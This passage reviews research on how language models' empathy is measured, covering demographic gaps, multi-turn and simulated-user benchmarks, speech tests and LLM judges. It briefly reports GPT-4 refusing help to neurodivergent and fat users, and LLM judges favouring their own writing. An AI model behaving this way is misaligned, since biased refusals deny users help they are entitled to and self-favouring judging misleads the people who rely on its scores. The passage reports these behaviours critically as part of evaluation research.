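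Yao and colleagues describe the variation in affective empathy as bias, but some of it seems appropriate. The prompts described Alzheimer's disease as incurable and heart disease as manageable, so most people would expect a doctor to show more sympathy for patients with Alzheimer's. The study also can't fully separate the effects of age and illness, because every child in it had obesity and every Alzheimer's patient was at least 70.

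The difference by education is more worrying. The models seem to have made their speeches for doctors both more technical and less warm. A cardiologist who learns that she has pancreatic cancer needs less medical explanation, but there is no obvious reason why she should need less comfort. Claude wrote at about a seventh-grade reading level for the least educated patients and a twelfth-grade level for those with medical degrees. Yao and colleagues treat the models' adjustment of reading level as a strength, although they found the speeches too complex overall.

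### Work from 2026

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model an identity changes its replies to people in distress. The study told three small models, all from 2024 or earlier, to play identities such as a Black person or an engineer, and used the EPITOME classifier to score 200 replies for each identity. Compared with playing just "a person", playing a Black person lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score for emotional reactions by 0.11 and raised its score for interpretations by 0.48. Playing an engineer had a similar effect. Neither pattern appeared consistently in the other two models, so these results are weak evidence about models in general.

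Ha and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They compared the models' internal activity for high-scoring and low-scoring replies to find a direction in that activity for each of the three EPITOME measures. Pushing a model's activity along a direction raises the corresponding score. But these directions captured only about 3% of the internal change that an assigned identity produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing along the direction for emotional reactions raised the score for all three racial identities tested but didn't make the scores equal. A developer who found that a model was colder in one role than another probably couldn't fix this by making it warmer in general.

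*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) used characters with 12 combinations of age, race and gender. Models gave each character's emotional reaction to headlines, before and after it was revealed whether the headlines were true. Racial disparities in the reactions remained after this was revealed. Like the ratings of in-groups and out-groups, these reactions are simulated, and they don't show how a model would treat a Black or an Asian user.

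The evidence on replies to users therefore comes mainly from models that newer ones have replaced. The large difference between the two Llama models is a good reason not to assume that current assistants have the same gaps, but it doesn't prove that they have none.

### Equal or tailored empathy?

Malik and colleagues ask whether a model should give every user the same empathetic response or adapt it to the person. The answer depends partly on what counts as equal treatment. Identical wording is easy to check, but it can serve some people worse than others. For example, a patient who left school early may struggle with an explanation written at a twelfth-grade level. A better goal is for all users to understand the response equally well, which may require different wording for different people.

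Tailoring is easiest to justify when a person's identity is relevant to the request. Suppose a user writes that she is sitting shiva for her father and asks for help postponing a meeting. A good response offers condolences and suggests a date after the Jewish week of mourning ends. If she instead asks about a spreadsheet formula, and her profile says that she is Jewish, her religion is irrelevant. Mentioning it would be odd, and giving her better or worse help because of it would be discrimination.

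The main objection to tailoring is that even an accurate generalisation about a group will be wrong about some of its members, and the models' generalisations were often inaccurate. The user also has little chance to correct a model that guesses from a label, since she may never learn why its tone changed. Treating everyone the same avoids these problems, but a single default style will suit some groups better than others.

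Hou and colleagues caution against removing every gap in empathy, because favouring one's own group can hold a community together and a careless correction could worsen existing imbalances of power. This caution applies more to people than to general assistants, which belong to none of their users' communities and so have no group of their own to favour.

A reasonable standard would require a model to be equally willing to help everyone and to take everyone's distress equally seriously. The model could change its vocabulary, examples and practical advice when the person has said something that makes the change useful. By this standard, GPT-4's refusals to neurodivergent and fat users were failures, while Claude's simpler explanations for less educated patients were not. The cooler tone towards doctors would be a failure unless doctors preferred it.

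Testing this would take two kinds of comparison. When a person's identity is irrelevant to the request, researchers can change the stated identity and check that the help stays the same. When it is relevant, they need members of the group to judge whether the adapted reply was better. None of these studies had group members rate the replies meant for them, and naming a culture in an English prompt does not replace testing in that culture's language. Ratings from group members would also show how much they disagree. If half of the doctors wanted comfort and half wanted only the facts, no rule based on their profession could suit them all, and asking each doctor would work better.

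## What changes when whole conversations or spoken replies are scored?

Asking people what they want takes at least one more turn, but most tests of empathy end after the first reply. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) notes that automated tests of emotional support typically use single questions and answers, or conversations of fewer than ten turns. A model can do well on these tests and still handle a longer conversation badly.

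Suppose the woman rejected from the nursing course keeps talking. After the model replies that three rejections would wear anyone down, she writes that a friend has just found a late vacancy. If the model answers that it's so sorry and that this must be exhausting, it has missed the change in her mood. If she then complains "You keep saying that", and the model apologises and repeats how hard this must be, it has ignored her objection too. A rater who saw any one of these replies without the rest of the conversation might still find it warm.

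### Good replies that add up to a bad conversation

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measured this kind of repetition. They trained a program to recognise ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. They ran it on 322 conversations in which people had sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, all now old, and on 50 conversations between people. For each tactic $T$, they calculated how often it came back in the supporter's next turn:

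$$\text{stickiness} = P(T \in \text{turn}_t \mid T \in \text{turn}_{t-1})$$

The average was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for the models. Some of this gap is expected because the models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns, and a tactic that common will often appear twice in a row. But the models were also much less likely to use a tactic if they had not used it in the previous turn, while for people the previous turn made little difference. The models therefore seem to settle into a pattern, although some users may have wanted advice throughout.

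A common automated measure of similarity in meaning gave people and models almost the same score, so it did not detect the repetition. Users may notice it, since higher stickiness went with less willingness to talk to the model again, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). Zhan and colleagues then trained two small models with a reward for both empathy and changing tactics from turn to turn. Empathy scores rose by an average of 25%, and the larger model repeated its tactics 26% less.

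*MATE* (2025), a study with real participants, illustrates how a first impression can mislead. After the first stage of the conversation, people felt closer to a chatbot that critiqued its own replies than to the ordinary version, by 0.53 standard deviations. By the third stage the difference was 0.22 and no longer significant. Participants' comments changed from surprise at how human the chatbot seemed to complaints that it was "too inhumanly positive". The study was too small to show that the advantage really shrank, since the third-stage estimate is compatible with anything from −0.23 to 0.68. But a test that stopped after the first stage would have shown a clear success. Single replies can also matter a great deal within a long conversation. Suh and colleagues found that one poor turn was associated with a much lower rating for the whole conversation.

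### HEART: people and models answer the same conversations

*HEART* (2026) compares people and models on conversations that are already under way. The conversations come from ESConv, a dataset introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021). It contains about 1,300 English text chats between pairs of crowdworkers. One worker describes a stressful situation, such as a conflict with a partner or money trouble, and rates the supporter's messages during the chat. The supporter has had brief training in exploring a problem, comforting the person and suggesting what to do. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) cautions that these supporters are peers, not professional counsellors, and that the chats are fairly short.

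HEART works in four steps:

1. The researchers picked 280 moments in ESConv where the seeker revealed distress or asked for help, and cut the conversation off there.
2. They added 20 adversarial histories, in which a language model had rewritten the seeker's messages to make them angry or resistant.
3. Three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians wrote the next reply to each of the 300 histories. So did each of 16 models. Replies were one to three sentences long.
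4. Human raters compared replies in pairs without knowing who wrote them or seeing a scoring guide. LLM judges did the same with a guide.

The guide has five dimensions. *Human alignment* is whether a thoughtful person might write the reply, and *empathic responsiveness* is whether the reply acknowledges and validates feelings. *Attunement* is whether it picks up the details and moods of the particular conversation, and *resonance* is whether it moves the conversation forward helpfully. *Task-following* is whether it stays within the supporter's role and respects safety.

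When human raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. LLM judges also favoured the models, and they agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The table shows some of the Elo ratings, with the scores out of 100 for two dimensions.

| Source of the reply | Elo rating | Empathic responsiveness | Attunement |
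|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,612 | 68.9 | 91.3 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1,604 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1,562 | 68.3 | 66.4 |
| Best human reply | 1,510 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,471 | 50.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,385 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| Original ESConv reply | 1,343 | 10.3 | 22.5 |

Eight of the 16 models ranked above the human entry, which is apparently the best of the three new human replies to each history, though the paper labels it both "Best Human" and "Average Human". The replies that supporters sent in the original ESConv chats came last. They were 167 points below the best new human replies, which were only 102 points below GPT-5. Picking the best of three explains part of the 167-point gap, and the original supporters were also typing in a live chat, while the new writers were composing a single message. As with the doctors on Reddit, how well the models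 compare with humans depends heavily on which human replies are used.

Hippocratic AI owns Polaris 4.0 and employs some of the paper's authors. They designed the scoring guide, and the paper also promotes the model's speed. The result may still be right, but Polaris's second place would be stronger evidence if an outside group had run the test. The instructions may also have helped all the models, because the models were prompted to acknowledge feelings, while the human writers were told mainly to sound natural.

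HEART's bigger limitation is that it compares only the final reply. A model reads a conversation but never has to respond to the results of its own earlier messages. A model that would say the same soothing thing five times in a row could score well, because it replies only once to each conversation history.

HEART offers some evidence about variety. The researchers labelled the replies with 15 support strategies, such as reframing a negative thought or offering hope. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the model families. This suggests that the models have a narrower range, but the human figure combines 12 writers, who could each rely on a few strategies and still use many as a group.

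On the adversarial histories, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to keep reassuring and solving problems. Leading models that had beaten the human baseline on ordinary histories only matched it on the adversarial ones. This result is tentative and needs a larger test, because there were only 20 such histories and a model rewrote all of them.

### Letting a simulated user answer back

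To test a whole conversation, someone has to play the user. Pre-written messages, like most of those in EQ-Bench 3, don't change in response to the model's replies. Hiring people solves this but is slow and expensive, and no two conversations will be alike. Researchers therefore increasingly have another language model play the user.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent. After every reply, the simulated user works out how the reply would make this person feel, updates a mood score, and writes its next message accordingly. The final mood score is the tested model's score.

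Across 100 scenarios, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the highest average score of 18 models, at 79.9. The August 2024 version scored 31.8. The ranking also differed from that of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's general preferences. GPT-4.1 ranked second in these scenarios but ninth on Arena.

The mood scores correlated at 0.82 with a standard questionnaire about helping relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3, the model that played the users, also filled in the questionnaire, based on the thoughts it had generated for them, so the correlation mostly shows that DeepSeek-V3 was consistent. A more useful check had four people read 100 moments from the conversations and say whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulation 85% of the time. This supports the direction of the mood changes but doesn't test their size, which also affects the final score.

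Other tests use simulated users to look for particular failures. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), models' replies became more redundant as conversations went on. *EIBench* (2026) includes scenarios where the model has to defend itself or repair a relationship as well as offer support. The models were better at offering support and building rapport than at keeping a boundary when the user pushed against it.

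### EMPA: scoring the path of a conversation

In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) go further by scoring the path a conversation takes. They started with long conversations from a paid team, extracted the moments that called for empathy, and had a language model build characters and crises around them. This produced more than 1,000 scenarios, of which they used 30. Sixteen are classed as hard or extreme, and half the simulated users are guarded and dislike generic comfort.

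One character, Lin Xiaoyue, is 23 and has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam. Her practice scores have stopped improving. She wants someone to understand why she took the risk. She doesn't want study tips, and "Hard work always pays off" irritates her. The tested model isn't given this description and has to infer it from what she says.

A conversation then runs as follows:

1. A judge model reads the character's description and rates how much she lacks in three areas: being understood (cognitive), having her feelings shared (affective), and feeling able to act (which EMPA calls proactive or motivational). The three numbers form her starting position, $P_0$. Zero in all three would mean that she needs nothing more.
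2. The simulated user and the tested model talk.
3. At regular intervals, the judge model marks progress and harm in each area, quoting evidence. Ordinary progress earns 1 point and a real breakthrough earns 3. Harm costs between 2 and 5.
4. A fourth model, the director, can release one of the character's memories, change the pace or end the conversation.

The marks for a turn form a vector $\vec{v}_t$, and its value depends on whether it points towards what the person lacks:

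$$\Delta E_t = \vec{v}_t \cdot \frac{-P_t}{\lVert P_t \rVert}$$

Suppose Lin starts at (−3, −4, −12), an invented vector of length 13. A reply that gives her a new understanding of her study problem earns 3 cognitive points, which are worth 3 × 3/13, or about 0.7. A reply that restores her belief in her goal earns 3 motivational points, which are worth 3 × 12/13, or about 2.8. A slogan that loses her 2 motivational points is worth about −1.8. A motivational point therefore counts four times as much as a cognitive one, because motivation is her main need.

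The final score combines three parts. Outcome (40%) covers how far the person's needs were met and the total useful work. Efficiency (20%) covers useful work per turn and how direct the path was. Stability (40%) covers how consistently the replies pointed the right way and how rarely they did harm. A score of 100 means the model met the benchmark, and scores can go higher. The paper reports testing 14 models, but its leaderboard lists 16. The table shows six of these models, with the three parts calculated from the published measures.

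| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113.0 | 121.4 | 94.3 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 104.1 | 103.5 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 102.2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 97.6 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104.1 | 59.9 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.3 | 57.4 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 23.2 | 41.3 | 33.7 |

Seed 2.0, from ByteDance, reached as good an outcome as Gemini 3 Pro, but much more slowly. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues call such models "safe stagnators" because they keep validating the user's feelings without helping the user move on. A test of single replies would probably miss this pattern. With guarded users who mainly needed emotional support, Claude 4.6 Opus still scored above 105, but every model outside the top three fell below 90.

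The formula gives efficiency points for a direct path even if it leads the wrong way, so Qwen 3 8B, which came last overall, scored higher for directness than the fourth-placed Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the paper's published scale for relief, 50 means no change and the bottom seven models all scored below 30, yet the paper says that only Llama 3.1 8B left users worse off.

Two experiments tested whether EMPA's score depends on what the character needs and whether it falls when replies offer hollow empathy. In the first, the researchers kept 251 replies the same but changed the character's needs, for example by making her main need a minor one. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, as it should. In the second, they replaced 98 replies with flattery, slogans or psychological jargon. EMPA's score fell by 4.4 points on average, while a model judging without EMPA's detailed criteria raised its score by 1.7.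 EMPA's instructions require the judge to penalise hollow empathy, so the result shows that the instructions work. It doesn't show whether real users would dislike the same replies.

### Is a simulated user enough like a person?

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues tried to check their scores against human ratings. Annotators studied a character's description, then rated each reply as that character would. The annotators disagreed so much that the researchers decided not to treat their ratings as ground truth. Many couldn't imagine being an elite climber or someone with a rare disease, and fell back on stereotypes.

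This is a fair objection to the human ratings, but it applies to the simulation too. If people can't predict how a climber would react, it is unclear why a language model could. The model may give more consistent answers, but it could be repeating the same stereotype each time. EMPA is more convincing as a test of whether a model can discover and meet needs that someone has written down.

The invented needs can also go beyond anything the user has said. In an example from *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The simulated mother rejects one cheerful reply as a customer service template and welcomes another because, she says, she is exhausted and needs comfort. A real mother who wrote this might be exhausted, or she might be enjoying the quiet.

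Simulated users are usually criticised for being too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 practical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles and lacked realistic frustration, so models succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. These tasks weren't about emotional support, but *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of simulated help-seekers, which rarely resist advice or hold back information. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), some peer supporters who practised with a simulated client found it unusually cooperative, and one said "Real people don't speak in paragraphs". The supporters still found its emotions believable enough to keep talking.

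EMPA's guarded characters partly address this complaint, but a user designed to reject stock phrases isn't necessarily more realistic than one designed to accept them. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) instead uses real people's words, splitting stories from Reddit into pieces and revealing them one turn at a time, as someone might in a chat. The details are real, but the original writers never saw the model's replies.

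Simulated users are most useful for finding failures. If a model repeats itself to a simulated user, it probably does so with people too. A high score is weaker evidence that the model will do well with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier studies in which results with simulated users were poor estimates of results with real ones.

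### Spoken replies

Speech carries information that a transcript leaves out. The way someone says "I'm fine" can suggest whether it is true, and kind words can be spoken in a bored voice. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept sound, all from 2025 or earlier. Each of its 1,885 items combines a recording of a human voice with a short written context.

The items vary one thing at a time. Some use the same recording in different contexts, so "Then just give him some money" might refer to a struggling relative or to a political candidate. Others keep the words and context but change the tone, so "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems" could be an angry person's complaint or a calm person's practical advice.

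GPT-5 rated, from 1 to 6, how well each model adapted its replies when the context or the speaker's tone changed. GPT-4o scored 4.9 and 4.4 on the two sets of items that varied the context, but only 2.2 on those that varied the tone. The other four models that can speak showed the same pattern, scoring 2.3 to 3.1 for tone. Replies should differ more when the context changes, because a new context brings new facts, but the low tone scores suggest that the models often responded to the words and ignored how they were spoken. One older model, Qwen-Audio, scored 4.6 for tone, mainly because it described the recordings instead of replying to the speaker.

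Luo and colleagues had planned to score the emotion in the models' voices, but gave up because most of the speech sounded neutral. People preferred the delivery of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni to that of GPT-4o, but three of the four models used as judges, including Qwen3-Omni itself, preferred GPT-4o's.

On a three-point scale, the best model judge seemed to agree with people about delivery 89% of the time, but under a lenient rule that also counted it as agreement when one side rated two voices equal and the other rated them a point apart. On a five-point scale, agreement was only 43%. Giving the judge a written description of the voice didn't solve the problem, because the speech tended to be described as calm and empathetic however it sounded.

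Timing matters in speech as well. *HEART* points out that people usually leave a gap of about 0.2 seconds between turns, while o3, one of its best-rated models, took nearly 14 seconds to begin a reply. Its raters compared written text, so the delay did not affect o3's ratings.

Few tests combine speech with several turns. *EmoS* (2026) does, using short conversations in which the user's mood changes in the last message and the voice is the main sign of the change. For example, a tense caller might hear good news and become elated. The model gets credit only for responding to the new mood, so it would fail if it kept soothing this caller.

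## Who can judge empathy reliably?

Trained experts, crowdworkers, the people who received the replies, and language models have all scored replies in these tests. LLM judges come close to experts when they apply clear criteria to text conversations about personal problems, and they agree with experts much more than crowdworkers do. Predicting how the recipient felt is a different task. The evidence for LLM judges is also weaker when they score replies that other models wrote.

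### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

In a 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Kumar and colleagues used 200 English conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Two of the datasets were EmpatheticDialogues and the Reddit part of EPITOME. In the third, Perceived Empathy, strangers wrote replies to people's recorded accounts of a difficult situation. In the fourth, Lend an Ear, people spent four minutes supporting a language model that played someone with trouble at work. The topics ranged from money problems and awkward social incidents to self-harm and discrimination, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*.

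Each of the four datasets has its own coding framework, with 21 questions in total. Three experts in empathic communication answered every question for the relevant conversations, giving 1,050 ratings per expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same, with a prompt that explained the framework and included three examples scored by experts. Hundreds of crowdworkers had rated the same conversations. The three models gave similar ratings, so the main results use Gemini's.

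Kumar and colleagues argue against treating experts' ratings as correct and grading a judge by how often it matches them, because experts often disagree for good reasons. The usual accuracy score, F1, also depends on how many points the scale has. Experts' F1 scores averaged 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point scale and only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale. Yet their weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as a small disagreement, was higher on Perceived Empathy (0.60 against 0.46).

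The researchers therefore used the experts' agreement with one another as the benchmark. A good judge should agree with the experts on questions where they agree closely with each other, but a question that divides them may be too vague for anyone to answer consistently. The table shows weighted kappas for some of the 21 questions. The first column gives the median across the three pairs of experts, and the other two compare Gemini and the crowd with the experts' median rating.

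| Question | Expert and expert | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores feelings and experiences (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Shows understanding of feelings, as one overall rating (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
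| Dismisses emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrates understanding by paraphrasing (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| States an understanding, or "interpretations" (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Gemini's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it judges empathy better than an expert, because it was compared with the median of three experts' ratings. Taking the median removes some individual quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single expert's ratings.

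Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. This is a problem for earlier results that rely on EPITOME's interpretations score. Crowdworkers with up to an hour's training found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations, while the experts found them in 20%. The widely used EPITOME classifier was trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

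The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more, or showed understanding. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap with the experts.

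Gemini's worst result was on dismissing emotions, one of the faults that an automated check most needs to catch. It also did poorly on the EmpatheticDialogues questions, where the experts agreed with each other least of the four frameworks. *Scoring with Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older study, asked four OpenAI models to rate the empathy of replies as bad, okay or good, without a detailed framework. The models matched human ratings 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Training one of them on human ratings raised this only to 55%.

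The three experts in the 2026 study also co-wrote it, and one had trained with another, so a different group might agree less. The model had also seen examples of expert scoring, which most of the crowd had not. Still, the results support using an LLM to judge text conversations between strangers about personal problems, when experts can apply the scoring framework consistently. The results don't cover speech, long relationships or requests for practical help. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the study did not test how well a model judges another model's writing.

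### Experts and laypeople on models' replies

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Two clinically trained annotators, two LLM judges and 94 American adults then scored replies on how much they soothed the person, reframed the situation, and endorsed the person's view of what happened and who was to blame. The table gives weighted kappas for about 60 replies.

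| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Laypeople's average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The LLM judges again agreed with experts more than laypeople did. Laypeople had particular trouble with endorsement. By majority vote, they spotted only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked, although these should have been the clearest ones. But the experts' agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), so their labels were a weak standard for judging everyone else.

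Laypeople judge empathy more reliably when the conversations they compare differ widely in quality. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge score people's attempts to support a simulated partner, then asked 150 other people which of two conversations showed more empathy. When the judge's scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than guessing. At five points they chose it 73% of the time, and at ten points 93%. Their overall ranking of 150 conversations had a correlation of 0.85 with the LLM judge's ranking. A crowd can therefore tell good support from bad, but may not help much in comparing two leading models whose replies are about equally good.

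The supporters were poor judges of themselves. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the LLM judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Their self-ratings were almost unrelated to the judge's scores.

### The people who received the replies

Experts look least reliable when the standard is what recipients felt. Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings matched recipients' ratings better than experts' ratings did, perhaps only because crowdworkers and recipients both rate generously.

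A recipient's rating can reflect whether they felt understood, which is a fact about the person rather than the text. It is therefore more than a noisy version of an expert's rating, even though an expert can be better at spotting textual features such as a paraphrase. A widow may find a clumsy sentence comforting because it mentions her husband by name, and an expert's low score would not show that she is mistaken. An LLM judge that closely copies experts will probably miss such reactions too. *SENSE-7* directly tests models on the harder task of predicting users' own ratings.

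Recipients are therefore the best judges of perceived empathy, and experts or well-tested LLM judges are better at identifying what a reply expresses. Replacing one kind of judge with the other changes what the test measures.

### Generic warmth and ambiguous cases

*HEART*, which compares pairs of replies in ongoing conversations, found that LLM judges and people chose the same reply 78.7% of the time, while two people agreed 79.5% of the time. If each option wins about half the time, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.57 and 0.59.

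Agreement fell to 61.3% (a kappa of about 0.23) on ambiguous cases, where the human raters had no clear consensus. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since no judge can agree with all the raters when they disagree with each other. But when the judges disagreed with people, they more often chose warm, generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

The LLM judges, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. Some of their agreement may therefore come from preferences that language models share, which adding more LLM judges to a panel wouldn't correct.

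### When the judge writes like the model it is judging

A language model acting as a judge may also favour replies that resemble its own. Language models estimate which words are likely to come next, and they assign higher probability to text in their own style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links judges' preference for their own writing to this higher probability. For example, a judge that would begin a reply with "I'm so sorry, that sounds incredibly hard" may rate a reply with that opening above a plainer one that suits the person better.

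Even a modest bias can change a ranking. Suppose users like models A and B equally, but the judge writes like A and chooses it in 60% of comparisons. On the Elo scale, A would lead by

$$400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right) \approx 70 \text{ points}$$

That is about the gap between first and sixth place in HEART. However, HEART's ranking doesn't look like simple favouritism, because Gemini was one of the judges and all three Gemini models still finished below the best human replies.

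This bias is difficult to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. If Qwen puts its answer third and the others put it fourth on average, Qwen has favoured itself by one place, even though it didn't rank that answer first. Every judge in the study favoured itself. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

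Another experiment suggests that style causes much of the models' preference for their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements picked from a shared list, so there was no prose style to recognise. Without labels, the preference disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

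The bias is clearer in some studies than in others. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found no strong sign that GPT-4o favoured itself, and GPT-4o's scores agreed most closely with people's on empathy and respectful tone. But it compared overall score distributions, a method that could miss a small bias. *EmplifAI* (2026), which covers medical conversations in Japanese, found that a Gemini judge agreed with people about smaller models' replies but not about GPT's stronger ones. It recommends choosing a judge more capable than the models being scored, which is impossible when testing the most capable model available.

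The choice of judge can also change a study's conclusions. Yao and colleagues, for example, found the age difference only when GPT-4o was the judge. A sensible precaution is to use judges from model families that are not being evaluated, and to compare their choices with people's on a sample of the replies being evaluated. Agreement with people on human-written replies, or on replies from weaker models, is not enough.

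### How an AI label changes ratings

In most comparisons, raters don't know whether a person or a model wrote each reply. This stops them from marking a reply down just because a machine wrote it, but users of an assistant normally know they are talking to a machine.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) tested whether knowing who wrote a reply affects how people judge it. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. Some participants were told who had written each reply and others weren't. The table shows GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings on a five-point scale and how often participants preferred its reply.

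| Human writers | Lead, source hidden | Lead, source shown | GPT-4 chosen, source hidden | GPT-4 chosen, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected for their compassionate replies | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

Labels cut the lead in compassion by more than half but did not remove it. The volunteers were experts, but they normally help people by telephone, so short written replies may not have shown their full skill. The raters were also judging replies to other people's experiences, not their own.

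The effect of labelling a reply as human or AI varies between studies. When Ruben and colleagues varied the stated author of medical replies, the actual author affected empathy ratings about three times as much as the label did (roughly 1 point against 0.3). Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested people who had described their own situations. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary of that study, recipients felt equally heard by people and AI when the labels were accurate, because the negative effect of the AI label cancelled out the advantage of the AI's wording.

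People may find a reply less empathetic if they even suspect that AI was involved. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study by Rubin and colleagues in which AI wrote every reply, but some carried a human label. Participants found the human-labelled replies less empathetic the more they suspected that the supposed author had used AI to edit them.

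Not everyone reacts this way. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that people who correctly identified a model's answers still rated them above therapists' answers. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, users of a stress-management chatbot were divided. One found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought the message was kind despite knowing it was automated. An average penalty for AI can therefore occur when some users strongly dislike it and others don't mind.

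### Rating AI higher but choosing a person

Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI, and labelled the source truthfully. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. They picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it. In the fourth study, people described six experiences of their own and chose a source for each. They later received up to two real replies, at most one from each source.

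| Participants | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults, own experiences | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The lead is measured in points on an agreement scale, for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. People chose humans more often than AI but rated the AI replies higher, which the researchers call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time.

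The ratings are probably somewhat biased in AI's favour, because people rated only the replies they had chosen to receive. In the third study, 13 of the 195 participants never chose AI and so never rated it. Others may have chosen AI in situations where they cared less about who replied. There is also no paradox if people want more from empathy than good wording. Someone may choose a friend's awkward condolences over a polished message because the friend cared enough to write.

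Participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, which complicates effort as a possible reason for wanting a human, although some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. Replies that seemed effortful also seemed more empathetic. In two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human writers, so a person who visibly tries can seem as empathetic as AI.

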